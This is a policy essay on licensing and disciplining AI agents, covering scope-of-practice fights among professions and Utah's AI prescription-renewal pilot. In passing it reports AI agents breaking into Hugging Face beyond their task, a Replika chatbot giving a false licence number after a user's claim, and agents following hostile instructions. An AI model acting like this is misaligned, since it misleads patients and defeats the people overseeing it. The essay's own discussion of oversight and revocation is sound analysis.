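A regulator that finds this too broad can issue a no-action letter, promising not to take enforcement action against one named service based on the facts its provider has submitted. Utah makes a similar promise by contract to each company in its AI prescribing pilots.

A regulator learns little from a general non-prosecution policy because it must rely on complaints, outside research and whatever data companies choose to share. A supervised trial, by contrast, requires companies to report results. A general policy works badly for eviction if tenants never discover that the chatbot got the deadline wrong. Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on outcomes is limited, and they call these policies a bridge to permanent reform. A regulator could also make reporting errors a condition of non-prosecution, but it would then need staff to read the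 reports.

### What a sanction does when the practitioner is software

Nurses who lose their licences lose their livelihoods, often after years of training. The threat also affects nurses who never come before a board, because they have seen others lose their licences.

Revoking a model's licence would not deprive it of a salary or a reputation, and would not make other AI systems more careful. A developer could write in the model's instructions that it will lose its licence if it breaks the rules, and the model might then behave better. But it would be responding to the instruction, which the developer could have written even if no licence existed.

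This is a sound objection to copying professional discipline unchanged, but discipline does more than deter. Suspension stops a surgeon from operating whether or not the surgeon minds being suspended, and taking an agent out of service protects people in the same way. Probation also works for software, as long as someone corrects the fault during it. If the kitchenware shop's refund agent started paying out on gift cards, the shop could have a clerk approve every refund until the developer had fixed the fault and the agent had passed its tests again.

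Deterrence can still work on the people and companies behind the agent. It may affect licensed supervisors most, since a lawyer who lets an agent cite invented cases in a filing can be suspended for carelessness. But threatening supervisors over faults they could not have seen or prevented is unfair and ineffective. The company that deployed the agent usually has more control, and the developer may be the only one able to change the model.

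Whether a fine deters a company depends on the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it. A company that cares only about money will test its product properly if testing costs less than the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If testing costs $100,000 and the company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying the $193,000 that DoNotPay paid, the expected penalty is $19,300, and it is cheaper not to test. At New York's proposed maximum of $15,000 a day, a violation lasting a year could cost $5,475,000. With the same one-in-ten chance, the expected penalty would be $547,500, far more than the cost of testing. This calculation leaves out lost customers, legal fees and the executives' consciences, which are further reasons to test.

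Enforcers must first work out whom to punish. Allensworth told Marketplace that if an unlicensed person wrote contracts for the public, the bar would know where to send a letter. When ChatGPT writes a contract, the user and the company that built the model both contributed, and an outsider can't easily find out what happened inside the company. Detailed records of an agent's actions would help, but only if investigators could get them.

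Courts have not yet settled how far developers are liable for harm. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a compilation of court records, found that by late October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The most important ruling came in 2025, in a suit by Megan Garcia, who alleged that Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a missing age check, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. It is unclear whether a chatbot's false licence number would count as a defect or as an expressed idea. The parties settled, so the court never decided whether the company was responsible.

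### When the company fails and the model survives

Large penalties deter only companies that can pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also pointed to high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, which reports debts of more than $50 million.

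Character.ai's chatbots may well outlast the company. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid over $32 million for the brand, website, apps and AI models. The buyer plans to keep the service running, so adult users would keep their characters and chat histories. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

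If an AI company can sell its model to a buyer with a clean record, a sanction that names only the company could end with the sale. A physician can't transfer a medical career this way. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its regulatory laws, but the state may still need to bring the new owner before the court. State attorneys general raised part of this problem two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, when they asked for protections for children and other consumers in any sale, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

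One remedy is to attach restrictions to the model as well as the company, so that they bind any buyer. Another is to require insurance and a bond, which can pay victims even if the company has failed. The Cicero Institute's model act requires both, though its $50,000 minimum bond would cover little of the loss if one fault injured hundreds of patients. A regulator could also require a named executive to answer for the system and bar that person from similar posts after a serious breach. That would restore something like the threat to a livelihood, but companies might give the post to somebody with little power.

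### Stopping the act beforehand

Discipline can't prevent the first breach by someone who doesn't expect to be caught, but technical limits can. A refund tool that rejects payments above $50, for example, will reject them from any agent, whether it has made an honest mistake or followed a hostile instruction.

An organisation can also revoke an agent's credentials. Under South and colleagues' scheme, a user can revoke the delegation token that an agent shows to a bank or a booking site. How quickly this takes effect depends on how the service checks the token. If the bank checks with the token's issuer before every payment, it can refuse the first payment after revocation. If it only checks the signature and expiry date, it will keep accepting the token until it expires. An agent that makes two payments a minute with a token valid for 15 minutes could make up to 30 payments after the token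 is revoked. Checking with the issuer each time prevents this, but payments will stop whenever the issuer's system is down.

Revocation must also apply to any sub-agents. If software checks the whole chain of delegation each time an agent acts, as in *Overlaying Governance*, revoking the first delegation stops every agent below it. But a sub-agent with its own password to the bank could still use the account.

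Revoking an agent's token protects only the services that the agent used it for. Other services could check a shared register of agents, much as hospitals check the National Practitioner Data Bank. The register might list each agent's identifier, the company responsible, the model it runs on, its permitted work and whether anyone has suspended it. A supplier's software would look up an unfamiliar purchasing agent before accepting its order.

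The data bank works because a physician remains the same person after moving to another state, but an operator can give a suspended agent a new identifier in seconds. The register would have to record the operator and the model, and investigators would have to link new entries to old ones. Dishonest operators might not register their agents at all. Banks could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but a person who receives an email from one would probably never check whether it was registered.

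A simpler use for a register is to catch false licence numbers. States already let the public look up licensed physicians, so a platform could have software check any licence number in a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The platform could also train its model never to claim a licence, but training alone is less dependable. White reports that the Replika chatbot first said it couldn't give medical advice, but supplied a false licence number after the reporter told the chatbot that it was a doctor.

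| Measure | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline of a licensed supervisor | Gives someone a personal reason to check the agent's work | Faults the supervisor could not see or prevent |
| Action for unauthorised practice | Can stop a service before anyone proves an injury | Services that investigators never find or test |
| Title protection and rules on false claims | Keeps customers from mistaking software for a professional | Bad work under an honest description |
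| Fines and damages | Can pay victims and make carelessness expensive | Companies with no money, and harm nobody traces |
| Technical limits and revoked credentials | Stop an act whatever its cause | Harm done with permissions the agent properly holds |
| A register of agents | Warns other organisations | Unregistered agents and old ones under new names |

Technical limits can't compensate the tenant who lost a home or judge conduct that nobody foresaw, as courts and boards can. The agent in the Oregon State Bar's example had permission to send the engagement letter, so no access rule would have stopped it. A disciplinary body could still ask afterwards whether the lawyer had supervised the agent properly.

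An organisation can act against an agent much faster than a board can act against a nurse. Boards investigate carefully and offer a hearing because a mistaken suspension could ruin someone's career. An agent has no career to lose, so a company can suspend it on suspicion and look for evidence afterwards. The suspension does disrupt service for the people who were relying on the agent. A shop can leave customers waiting a few days for refunds, but a clinic that suspends an agent handling prescriptions needs a pharmacist or physician ready to take over that afternoon.

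## Scope disputes: who decides how far authority extends

Boards and courts enforce the current legal boundary. Occupations fight over whether to move it, and opponents of a wider scope call the expansion "scope creep". Employers and security engineers use similar phrases for other problems, which need different remedies.

### Three meanings of "scope creep"

When a legislature lets pharmacists prescribe contraception, nobody has broken a rule, though physicians may call it scope creep. Legislators made the change on purpose and can reverse it. People who think the change is unwise have to persuade legislators, and the best safeguard is good evidence before the vote.

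Duties can also grow by habit. A clinic's receptionist may start telling callers which symptoms can wait until Monday. Callers find this helpful and the nurses like getting fewer calls, so nobody objects. The clinic needs a manager who compares what the receptionist does with the job description and either gives the extra work to someone with the right training or stops it.

An AI agent can accumulate permissions in a similar way when staff give it access to a system for one job and forget to revoke that access. Security engineers call this privilege creep, and expiry dates and regular access reviews can fix it. An agent may also act beyond its task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. To guard against this, a deployer needs technical limits, tests of the model's conduct and a quick way to shut the agent down.

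All of this could happen to the kitchenware shop's refund agent in one month. The head of customer service raises its refund limit from $50 to $200. The clerks start sending it warranty claims because it answers faster than they can. After the trouble with the kettles, an engineer gives it access to every customer's home address so it can write to the buyers, and leaves that access in place afterward. An expiry date would end the access to addresses but wouldn't show whether $200 is a sensible limit. Testing the agent on $200 refunds wouldn't reveal the warranty claims, and someone would have to read its cases to find them.

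Deliberate changes cause the longest disputes, because they determine who gets the work and the income.

### Physicians and nurse practitioners

Loretta Ford, a nurse, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started the first nurse practitioner programme at the University of Colorado in 1965 to bring care to children in places with too few doctors. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' organisation, has spent decades opposing bills that would let nurse practitioners work without a physician. It also leads a partnership that gives state medical societies grants to fight such bills.

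The AMA's best argument is that physicians get far more clinical training, by its count 12,000 to 16,000 hours compared with about 500 to 750 for a nurse practitioner. The difference may not matter for a sore throat. But a patient who is tired and losing weight could have diabetes, depression or cancer, and if it is cancer, a clinician who has rarely seen it may treat the patient for depression. The patient won't know that anything went wrong until months later. Because such cases are rare, a trial that finds similar average results could easily miss the difference.

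Nurse practitioners reply that training hours don't measure how well patients do. The AMA's figure also leaves out their earlier training and work as registered nurses. Randomised trials have generally found that patients do about as well with nurses as with doctors, at least in the kinds of care the trials covered. And many rural patients would have no one to treat them without an unsupervised nurse practitioner. Elizabeth Brake gave up her clinic in West Plains, Missouri, because of the supervision rule, which did nothing to provide her patients with a psychiatrist.

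The AMA answers that nurse practitioners tend to work in the same areas as physicians, so independence won't fix rural shortages. That weakens the claim that independence improves access to care, but it doesn't show that supervision makes patients safer. Both sides also have money at stake, since some nurse practitioners pay physicians to supervise them.

The evidence supports the nurse practitioners' position on routine care and follow-up, and gives some support to the AMA's position on emergency patients who arrive without a diagnosis. A legislature could therefore set different rules for different work. Most bills would instead grant independence to the whole occupation, which makes compromise difficult. Some states have compromised by granting independence after a set amount of experience. New York, for example, lets nurse practitioners drop their agreement with a physician after 3,600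 hours of practice. Through changes like this, nurse practitioners have slowly gained more independence.

### Washington's legal technicians

Lawyers had a shorter dispute that ended differently. In June 2012 the Washington Supreme Court created the limited license legal technician, the first American licence of its kind, over the objections of the state bar's governing board. The court began with family law, where many people go through a divorce or custody case without a lawyer. Technicians could advise clients, choose and complete court forms, open their own offices and set their own fees. At first they could not negotiate for a client or speak in court, but the state Supreme Court loosened these limits in 2019.

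To qualify, a candidate needed an associate degree, further law courses, three examinations and 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer, about a year and a half full-time. The first technicians started work in 2015. By 2020 only about 40 were active.

In June 2020 the court voted 7–2 to stop admitting new technicians. Chief Justice Debra Stephens cited the programme's running cost and the small number of people interested in it. Justice Barbara Madsen dissented, objecting to both the decision and how the court reached it. Existing technicians kept their licences, and the court gave students time to finish.

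Neither reason was harm to clients, and Green and Murphy cite research in which adjudicators reported being satisfied with the Washington technicians' work. They argue that courts setting up these programmes have copied too much from lawyer licensing. The training takes so long and costs so much, for such a narrow range of work, that few people apply. On that view, the Washington court helped cause the low numbers it later gave as a reason for closing the programme.

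Other states went ahead anyway. Utah licensed its first paralegal practitioners in 2019 to handle family cases, evictions and small debts. Arizona's legal paraprofessionals, who began work in 2021, may also represent clients in court, including on minor criminal charges that carry no jail term. Oregon and Colorado have since created their own licences.

Utah also runs a trial programme in which people and companies other than lawyers can offer legal services under state supervision. Green and Murphy report roughly one complaint per 4,011 services by January 2024. This rate is low, but clients who never discover that the advice was wrong have no reason to complain.

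They find no state where these new providers serve people on low and middle incomes on a significant scale. They propose that courts test candidates only on the work they will do, let them charge fees, and require a lawyer's supervision only early in their careers. Federal agencies already do something similar. For example, patent agents, who are not lawyers, have long represented inventors independently.

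A regulator could repeat Washington's mistake with AI by requiring so much testing for such a narrow task that nobody offers the service. But a developer can spread the cost of one examination over thousands of customers, whereas each technician had to recover the cost of an education from their own clients. Heavy requirements would therefore be a bigger obstacle for a housing charity with a single chatbot than for a large AI company.

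### The dentists who stopped the teeth whiteners

The Washington bar opposed the technicians, but a court made the decisions. In many occupations, competitors sit on the body that decides.

North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of whom were practising dentists elected by other dentists. By 2003, salons and shopping-mall kiosks were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices rather than injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the whiteners left the market.

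The Federal Trade Commission charged North Carolina's dental board with breaking competition law. The board claimed the immunity that states generally have when they regulate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it, 6–3, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of each anticompetitive decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market.

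The ruling left open whether kiosks can whiten teeth safely, and it left legislatures free to favour any provider they choose. If North Carolina's legislature had reserved whitening for dentists by statute, the board could have enforced that statute. Similarly, physicians may lobby for a law against AI prescribing, and a state may pass one. But a medical board controlled by practising physicians would take a legal risk if it ordered AI services to close based on its own reading of a vague practice act and no state official reviewed the order.

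States still have a good reason to appoint practitioners to boards, because outsiders might not recognise a dangerous dose. Allensworth told Marketplace that boards know their own profession extremely well but are "not expert in regulation". She expects boards made up mostly of practitioners to remain slow to accept technology.

### Evidence before a scope changes

Some states require a "sunrise" review before an occupation gets a new licence or a wider scope. In Washington State, a legislative committee can send a proposal to the Department of Health. The occupation has to describe the problem, the training its members have, the alternatives it considered and the benefit to the public. Opponents comment, the department makes a recommendation, and the legislators decide. For an unlicensed health occupation, state law sets three conditions:

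1. Unregulated practice can clearly harm the public.
2. The public needs an assurance of competence and can expect to benefit from it.
3. No cheaper measure would protect people effectively.

A review like this requires people who want a change to give reasons that others can check. But the legislature can ignore the recommendation, much of the evidence comes from the two occupations in dispute, and an occupation can't easily show that its members do something safely when it is a crime for them to do it.

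California deals with that last problem by suspending its scope rules for particular pilot projects. In one project, from 2007 to 2011, nurse practitioners, midwives and physician assistants learned to perform early abortions by suction, which state law then reserved for physicians. Complications followed 1.8% of 5,675 procedures by the newly trained group and 0.9% of 5,812 by physicians. Most of the complications were minor. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of up to two percentage points would be acceptable. The legislature changed the law in 2013.

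Someone who saw only the results could have reported either that complications doubled or that more than 98% of patients in each group had none. Choosing the acceptable difference in advance stops either side from choosing it to fit the results. The choice may still be wrong, and a different group of people might have insisted on a smaller difference.

### The American Medical Association on AI

The AMA now uses some of the arguments it made against nurse practitioners to oppose independent practice by AI. Its policy calls for a "qualified human" to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, and defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner would not qualify, even in a state that lets nurse practitioners work without physician supervision.

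The AMA reports that its delegates adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". One of the policies grew out of a resolution from Texas, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The Texas association opposes AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool.

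Tyroch (2026), a physician, wanted the AMA to go further and proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* that it draft a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The proposal cited Utah's first prescribing pilot and the Cicero Institute's model act as reasons for concern. By November the AMA had a new policy on the subject, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* rejects licensing AI as a physician.

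Other AMA documents are more permissive. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in August under the heading "An Enduring Scope of Practice", states that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". The AMA expects some clinical work to move to other professionals, patients and technology. In October, Bruce (2026) reported on a further AMA framework, whose main principle is that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence.

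These positions are compatible if an AI system may earn more authority under a physician but never a physician's licence. But under the August framework, physicians also help define which responsibilities stay with them. They have knowledge that nobody else has, so it would be foolish to leave them out. They also have an interest in the answer, as North Carolina's dentists did, so they shouldn't have the final say.

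The AMA's position on liability is stronger. Its policy holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for misdiagnoses and system failures, and should carry insurance. The Cicero Institute, which disagrees with the AMA about nearly everything else here, would also require insurance.

### The case against keeping a physician in the loop

On 17 August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay on the other side. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his colleagues expect the gap to widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it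 may lose their skills. They reject the view of Robert Wachter, Emanuel's co-author on the licensing proposal, that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be the "economy class".

Its most important claim is that once AI is consistently better than physicians, physicians who correct it will make care worse. The reason is arithmetical. Suppose a physician who reviews an AI system's decisions notices and corrects half of its errors, but also wrongly overrules one correct decision in 200. In 10,000 cases:

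- If the AI is right 90% of the time, it makes 1,000 errors. The physician corrects 500 and adds 45, which leaves 545.
- If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, it makes 10 errors. The physician corrects 5 and adds about 50, which leaves 55.

Physician review helps only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. If the AI's error rate is e, and the physician corrects a share c of the errors and wrongly overrules a share w of the correct decisions, then c × e must be greater than w × (1 − e). With the figures above, review helps only if the AI's error rate is above about 1%.

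This is a strong argument against having someone approve every decision of a very accurate system. Anthropic's experiment with its coding agent also supports this view, since human approvers added little to an automatic check. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published by BMJ Digital Health & AI, also notes that AI alone can outperform people assisted by the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks.

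But the calculation gives every error equal weight. The review is worth having if the five errors the physician corrects are fatal doses and the fifty new ones each delay a treatment by a day. The calculation also applies only to a physician who can change the decision. Someone who checks a sample afterwards can find a dangerous pattern without changing any correct decisions.

Nobody yet knows how often the AI is right with real patients. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Eric Topol, a physician who writes about AI, objects that the studies were not of real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics, which he blames on a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment. epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

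Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* because quality improvement in medicine often measures processes associated with good outcomes, and those processes can improve without patients doing better. Medicare once graded hospitals on how quickly they gave antibiotics for pneumonia, and some patients who didn't have pneumonia were given antibiotics. Prescribing according to guidelines is also a process of this kind.

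Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who wrote the essay, have interests too. According to Southwick, Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online. Those interests are a reason to want independent trials, just as physicians' incomes are a reason to check the AMA's claims.

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the essay that he didn't think "simply performing a diagnostic test" was the practice of medicine. He presumably meant that medicine is more than a set of tasks, which is true, but practice acts reserve tasks for licensed practitioners. If a task isn't the practice of medicine, the ban on unlicensed practice gives a state no reason to stop a machine from doing it.

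### Six votes out of nine

The Cicero Institute wrote its model act partly to keep physicians from blocking AI. In the act's findings, it warns against rules that protect the economic interests of existing health professions. The act creates an advisory board of nine members, whom the governor appoints and can remove at any time. Four are licensed health workers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as health technology, ethics and AI. The division director, a state official, makes the licensing decisions.

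Two-thirds of the board, or six of its nine members, must approve any general rule the director proposes that would materially narrow what licensed AI services may do or make it materially harder to enter the market. The director must also publish findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that the rule is the least restrictive way to deal with it.

Suppose several AI services prescribe doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys. The director proposes that a pharmacist check every such prescription. The four health workers and the public member vote in favour, and the four experts vote against. The rule fails despite its five-to-four majority. The membership clause does not bar those experts from working for AI companies. The director could still discipline each company separately, but that would take longer and might miss a company whose patients had not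 yet come to harm.

The director can move a company from supervised to autonomous work without a vote if its trial data are good enough, but a general rule to narrow what AI services may do needs six votes and a published justification.

The institute has a serious reason for this. If patients now wait months for a specialist, a restriction can harm them just as a faulty AI system can, and a licensing board may never hear about the people who went without care. The demand for written evidence is sensible, and Washington's sunrise law similarly discourages restrictions where there is no clear danger. The two-thirds vote is harder to defend. North Carolina's board was a problem because people with a financial interest controlled it, and the Supreme Court's solution was supervision by someone without such an interest. The act instead lets a different minority block the decision, and some of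 its members may also have a financial interest.

### Whether the pressure now runs the other way

Nurse practitioners and legal technicians asked established professions for a share of the work, and the professions had more money and better connections than they did. Developers of medical AI are much stronger applicants. The Cicero Institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, is a venture capitalist. Doctronic, the company in Utah's first prescribing pilot, raised $20 million in 2025, according to an article that Tyroch cites. The company got the pilot through an agreement with a state office, and the state's medical licensing board protested.

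Physicians still have political influence. The AMA is one of the biggest lobbying organisations in the country, and seven states have banned AI therapy. Medicine therefore faces pressure in both directions, and each side has good reason to look for flaws in the other's evidence.

Outside medicine, there may be nobody to oppose giving an agent more authority. No profession holds a licence to pay suppliers or issue refunds, for example. A developer can also expand what agents do by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did with auto mode after running its own experiment. A company that deploys agents should assign someone to look for reasons not to expand their authority, the role the AMA plays in medicine. At the kitchenware shop, the head of fraud prevention would be a natural choice.

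### What to require before an agent's authority grows

Results from supervised work can make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a clinic's AI system handles 5,000 cases under a physician, who corrects 40 dangerous decisions, while five others reach patients. The recorded failure rate is 0.1%, but without the physician there could have been 45 failures, or 0.9%. A state deciding whether the system may work alone therefore needs to know what the system proposed before anyone corrected it. The Cicero Institute's rule on autonomy doesn't specify this information, though a director could ask for it.

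Authority can also change how other people behave. The refund agent may have made almost no mistakes at $50, but fraudsters have more reason to pursue a $200 refund than the price of an $18 mug. The shop could first let the agent recommend decisions on claims between $50 and $200 while clerks make them. This would show whether the agent judges honest claims well, but not much about fraud, because fraudsters would still be dealing with clerks. The shop should therefore then raise the limit for a small share of customers and watch the losses.

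Whoever decides should set the acceptable error rate before seeing the results, as the California researchers did, and should have someone other than the developer collect them. The FDA may move in this direction. Axios reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 that considered assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to physicians. The evidence should also match the new task. Good results with refill requests, for example, are weak evidence that a system can make new diagnoses.

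Taking authority away from an agent should usually be easier than adding to it. If the shop wrongly cuts the refund limit back to $50, some customers wait for a clerk, but wrongly raising the limit may lose the shop thousands of dollars before anyone notices. This is less clear in a town with no doctor, where cutting an AI system's authority may leave patients without care. A state could let one official restrict a system immediately and have the restriction lapse after 90 days unless a board with no financial interest in the outcome confirmed it by a simple majority. Patients would get quick protection, and a company with a safe product would wait at most three months for a decision.

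## Utah's pilots: AI systems allowed to prescribe within limits

Utah can end an AI system's authority to prescribe at any time and for any reason, because it grants that authority by contract. The contracts come from the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024 to study AI and test it under temporary exceptions to state rules. The office's director, Zach Boyd, cited Utah's scope-of-practice laws when explaining the first prescribing pilot to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

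That pilot lets software renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The software comes from Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant and a video service staffed by physicians. Utah signed the agreement in October 2025. The service went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Utah announced the agreement on 6 January 2026, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the pilot the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

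### A promise not to enforce

Utah calls these contracts regulatory mitigation agreements. Each one temporarily suspends named state rules for one AI product. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, both the office and the agency that enforces the rules must sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

The contract with Doctronic is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. All three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October, although it is titled a draft. Under one clause, Doctronic "may" use its AI to authorise renewals. The next clauses back this permission with a promise from the Division not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the terms and the AI does nothing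 beyond the renewals described.

Under the contract, the Division also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on Doctronic's renewals, provided that the physician relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. A Missouri physician who ignored the required chart reviews, by contrast, could face discipline. The Division's promise is hard to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describes the licensing standards for clinicians in its pilots as "untouched".

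Doctronic's protection falls short of a licence. States normally offer a hearing before they revoke a licence, but Doctronic loses its protection as soon as the office gives notice. The company also cannot transfer the protection without the office's written consent. If Doctronic failed and sold its software, as Character.AI is doing, the buyer would need Utah's permission to keep renewing prescriptions.

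Patients keep their right to sue. The Division gives up enforcement, but the rest of the state government keeps its legal remedies, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two agencies that arise from its work. But Doctronic's terms of service told users that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the first term and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The office now says that its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, though a self-insured start-up may not have enough money to pay a large claim.

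### What Doctronic's system may do

The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The contract includes a fixed list of drugs, ranging from blood-pressure tablets to antidepressants and contraceptives. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 of them. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

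A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside service. Before discussing the request, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
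3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between pharmacies and prescribers. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a Utah physician.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests.
5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends the renewal or refers the patient to a physician.

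Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. The system must also refer a case when information conflicts or when the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The contract doesn't specify those thresholds, so this part of the scope is much vaguer than the drug list.

The second step also has a gap. If the software can't match the patient's name to the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. A patient who changed their name after a wedding and has three tablets left needs a physician more than a technician, but has to think to ask for one.

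Each month Doctronic reports how many requests its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, any complaints, and any harm it has learned of. It also sends a random selection of cases with the patients' identities removed.

### Three phases of review

As signed, the contract required physicians to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals directly to pharmacies and physicians would review every one afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month, examine the referred cases every quarter and conduct a wider review every year.

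Utah has since amended the first threshold. Each group of medicines now moves to the second phase separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The drug list has at least nine classes, including cardiovascular and mental health drugs. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

This is a considerable improvement, since 250 correct renewals of cholesterol tablets provide almost no evidence of how a system will handle blood thinners. But aspirin is in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so physicians might approve 250 prescriptions in that class and see very few for the riskier drugs.

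The contract names benchmarks for moving between phases, including how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves a request and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later benchmarks include patient satisfaction and speed. The contract sets no figures for any of them, so a reader could not tell from it whether Doctronic had passed. Officials may have set a figure elsewhere, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a system ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate. The approval rate is a strange benchmark because the AI could raise it by approving doubtful requests.

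Bressman's warning about letting developers set the terms applies here. Doctronic wrote the safety protocol in its application, which became part of the contract. Officials reply that companies only propose benchmarks, which the state approves with clinicians' advice. That partly answers the concern, but a company that writes the first draft also chooses what to measure.

### The medical board's protest

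On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep getting refills without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the two agencies' directors noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed and that the board's role was advisory. They also suggested that the members should have acted in a public meeting. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch and that a physician was still approving every refill. The directors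 offered to share the pilot's data with the board and seek its views on future proposals.

Physician approval was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which most patients would receive their drugs before a physician had looked at the request.

The board also had a point about consultation. After the launch, members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned some drugs on the list, including those for irregular heartbeat. One of these, flecainide, can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms, but the state's reviewers had let it through. The office recommended removing flecainide in May and has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. If the office had asked the boards first, it might have caught both drugs before patients could request them.

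Practising physicians in Utah cannot block a competitor, so the state avoids the trouble North Carolina had with its dentists. But Utah went to the other extreme by leaving physicians out until the service was running. A working group of the medical board now meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

Other groups took up the board's argument. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wrote to the office that a state cannot treat renewal as a low-risk administrative exercise. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, asked the board to oppose renewals without advance physician review until independent evidence showed they were safe. Its members, like the AMA's, have an interest in keeping this work, but its comments on the evidence are sound.

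### Whether the AI needs the patient's medical record

Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has received. It doesn't reliably show recent blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a note that a specialist wanted to stop the drug. The office's May memorandum considered three options:

- require Doctronic to obtain the patient's electronic record, or else give the patient a free video visit with a clinician;
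- recommend one or the other, and record the reason if a patient declines both;
- leave the pilot as it was.

The office recommended the second. Its best argument was that ordinary renewals are also based on little information. A busy practice may approve refills from a queue with little review, and telehealth companies often renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. It would be odd to hold an AI system to a standard that many physicians don't meet.

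The comparison has limits, some of which the office admits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, usually with a 30-day supply, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days and then renew it again.

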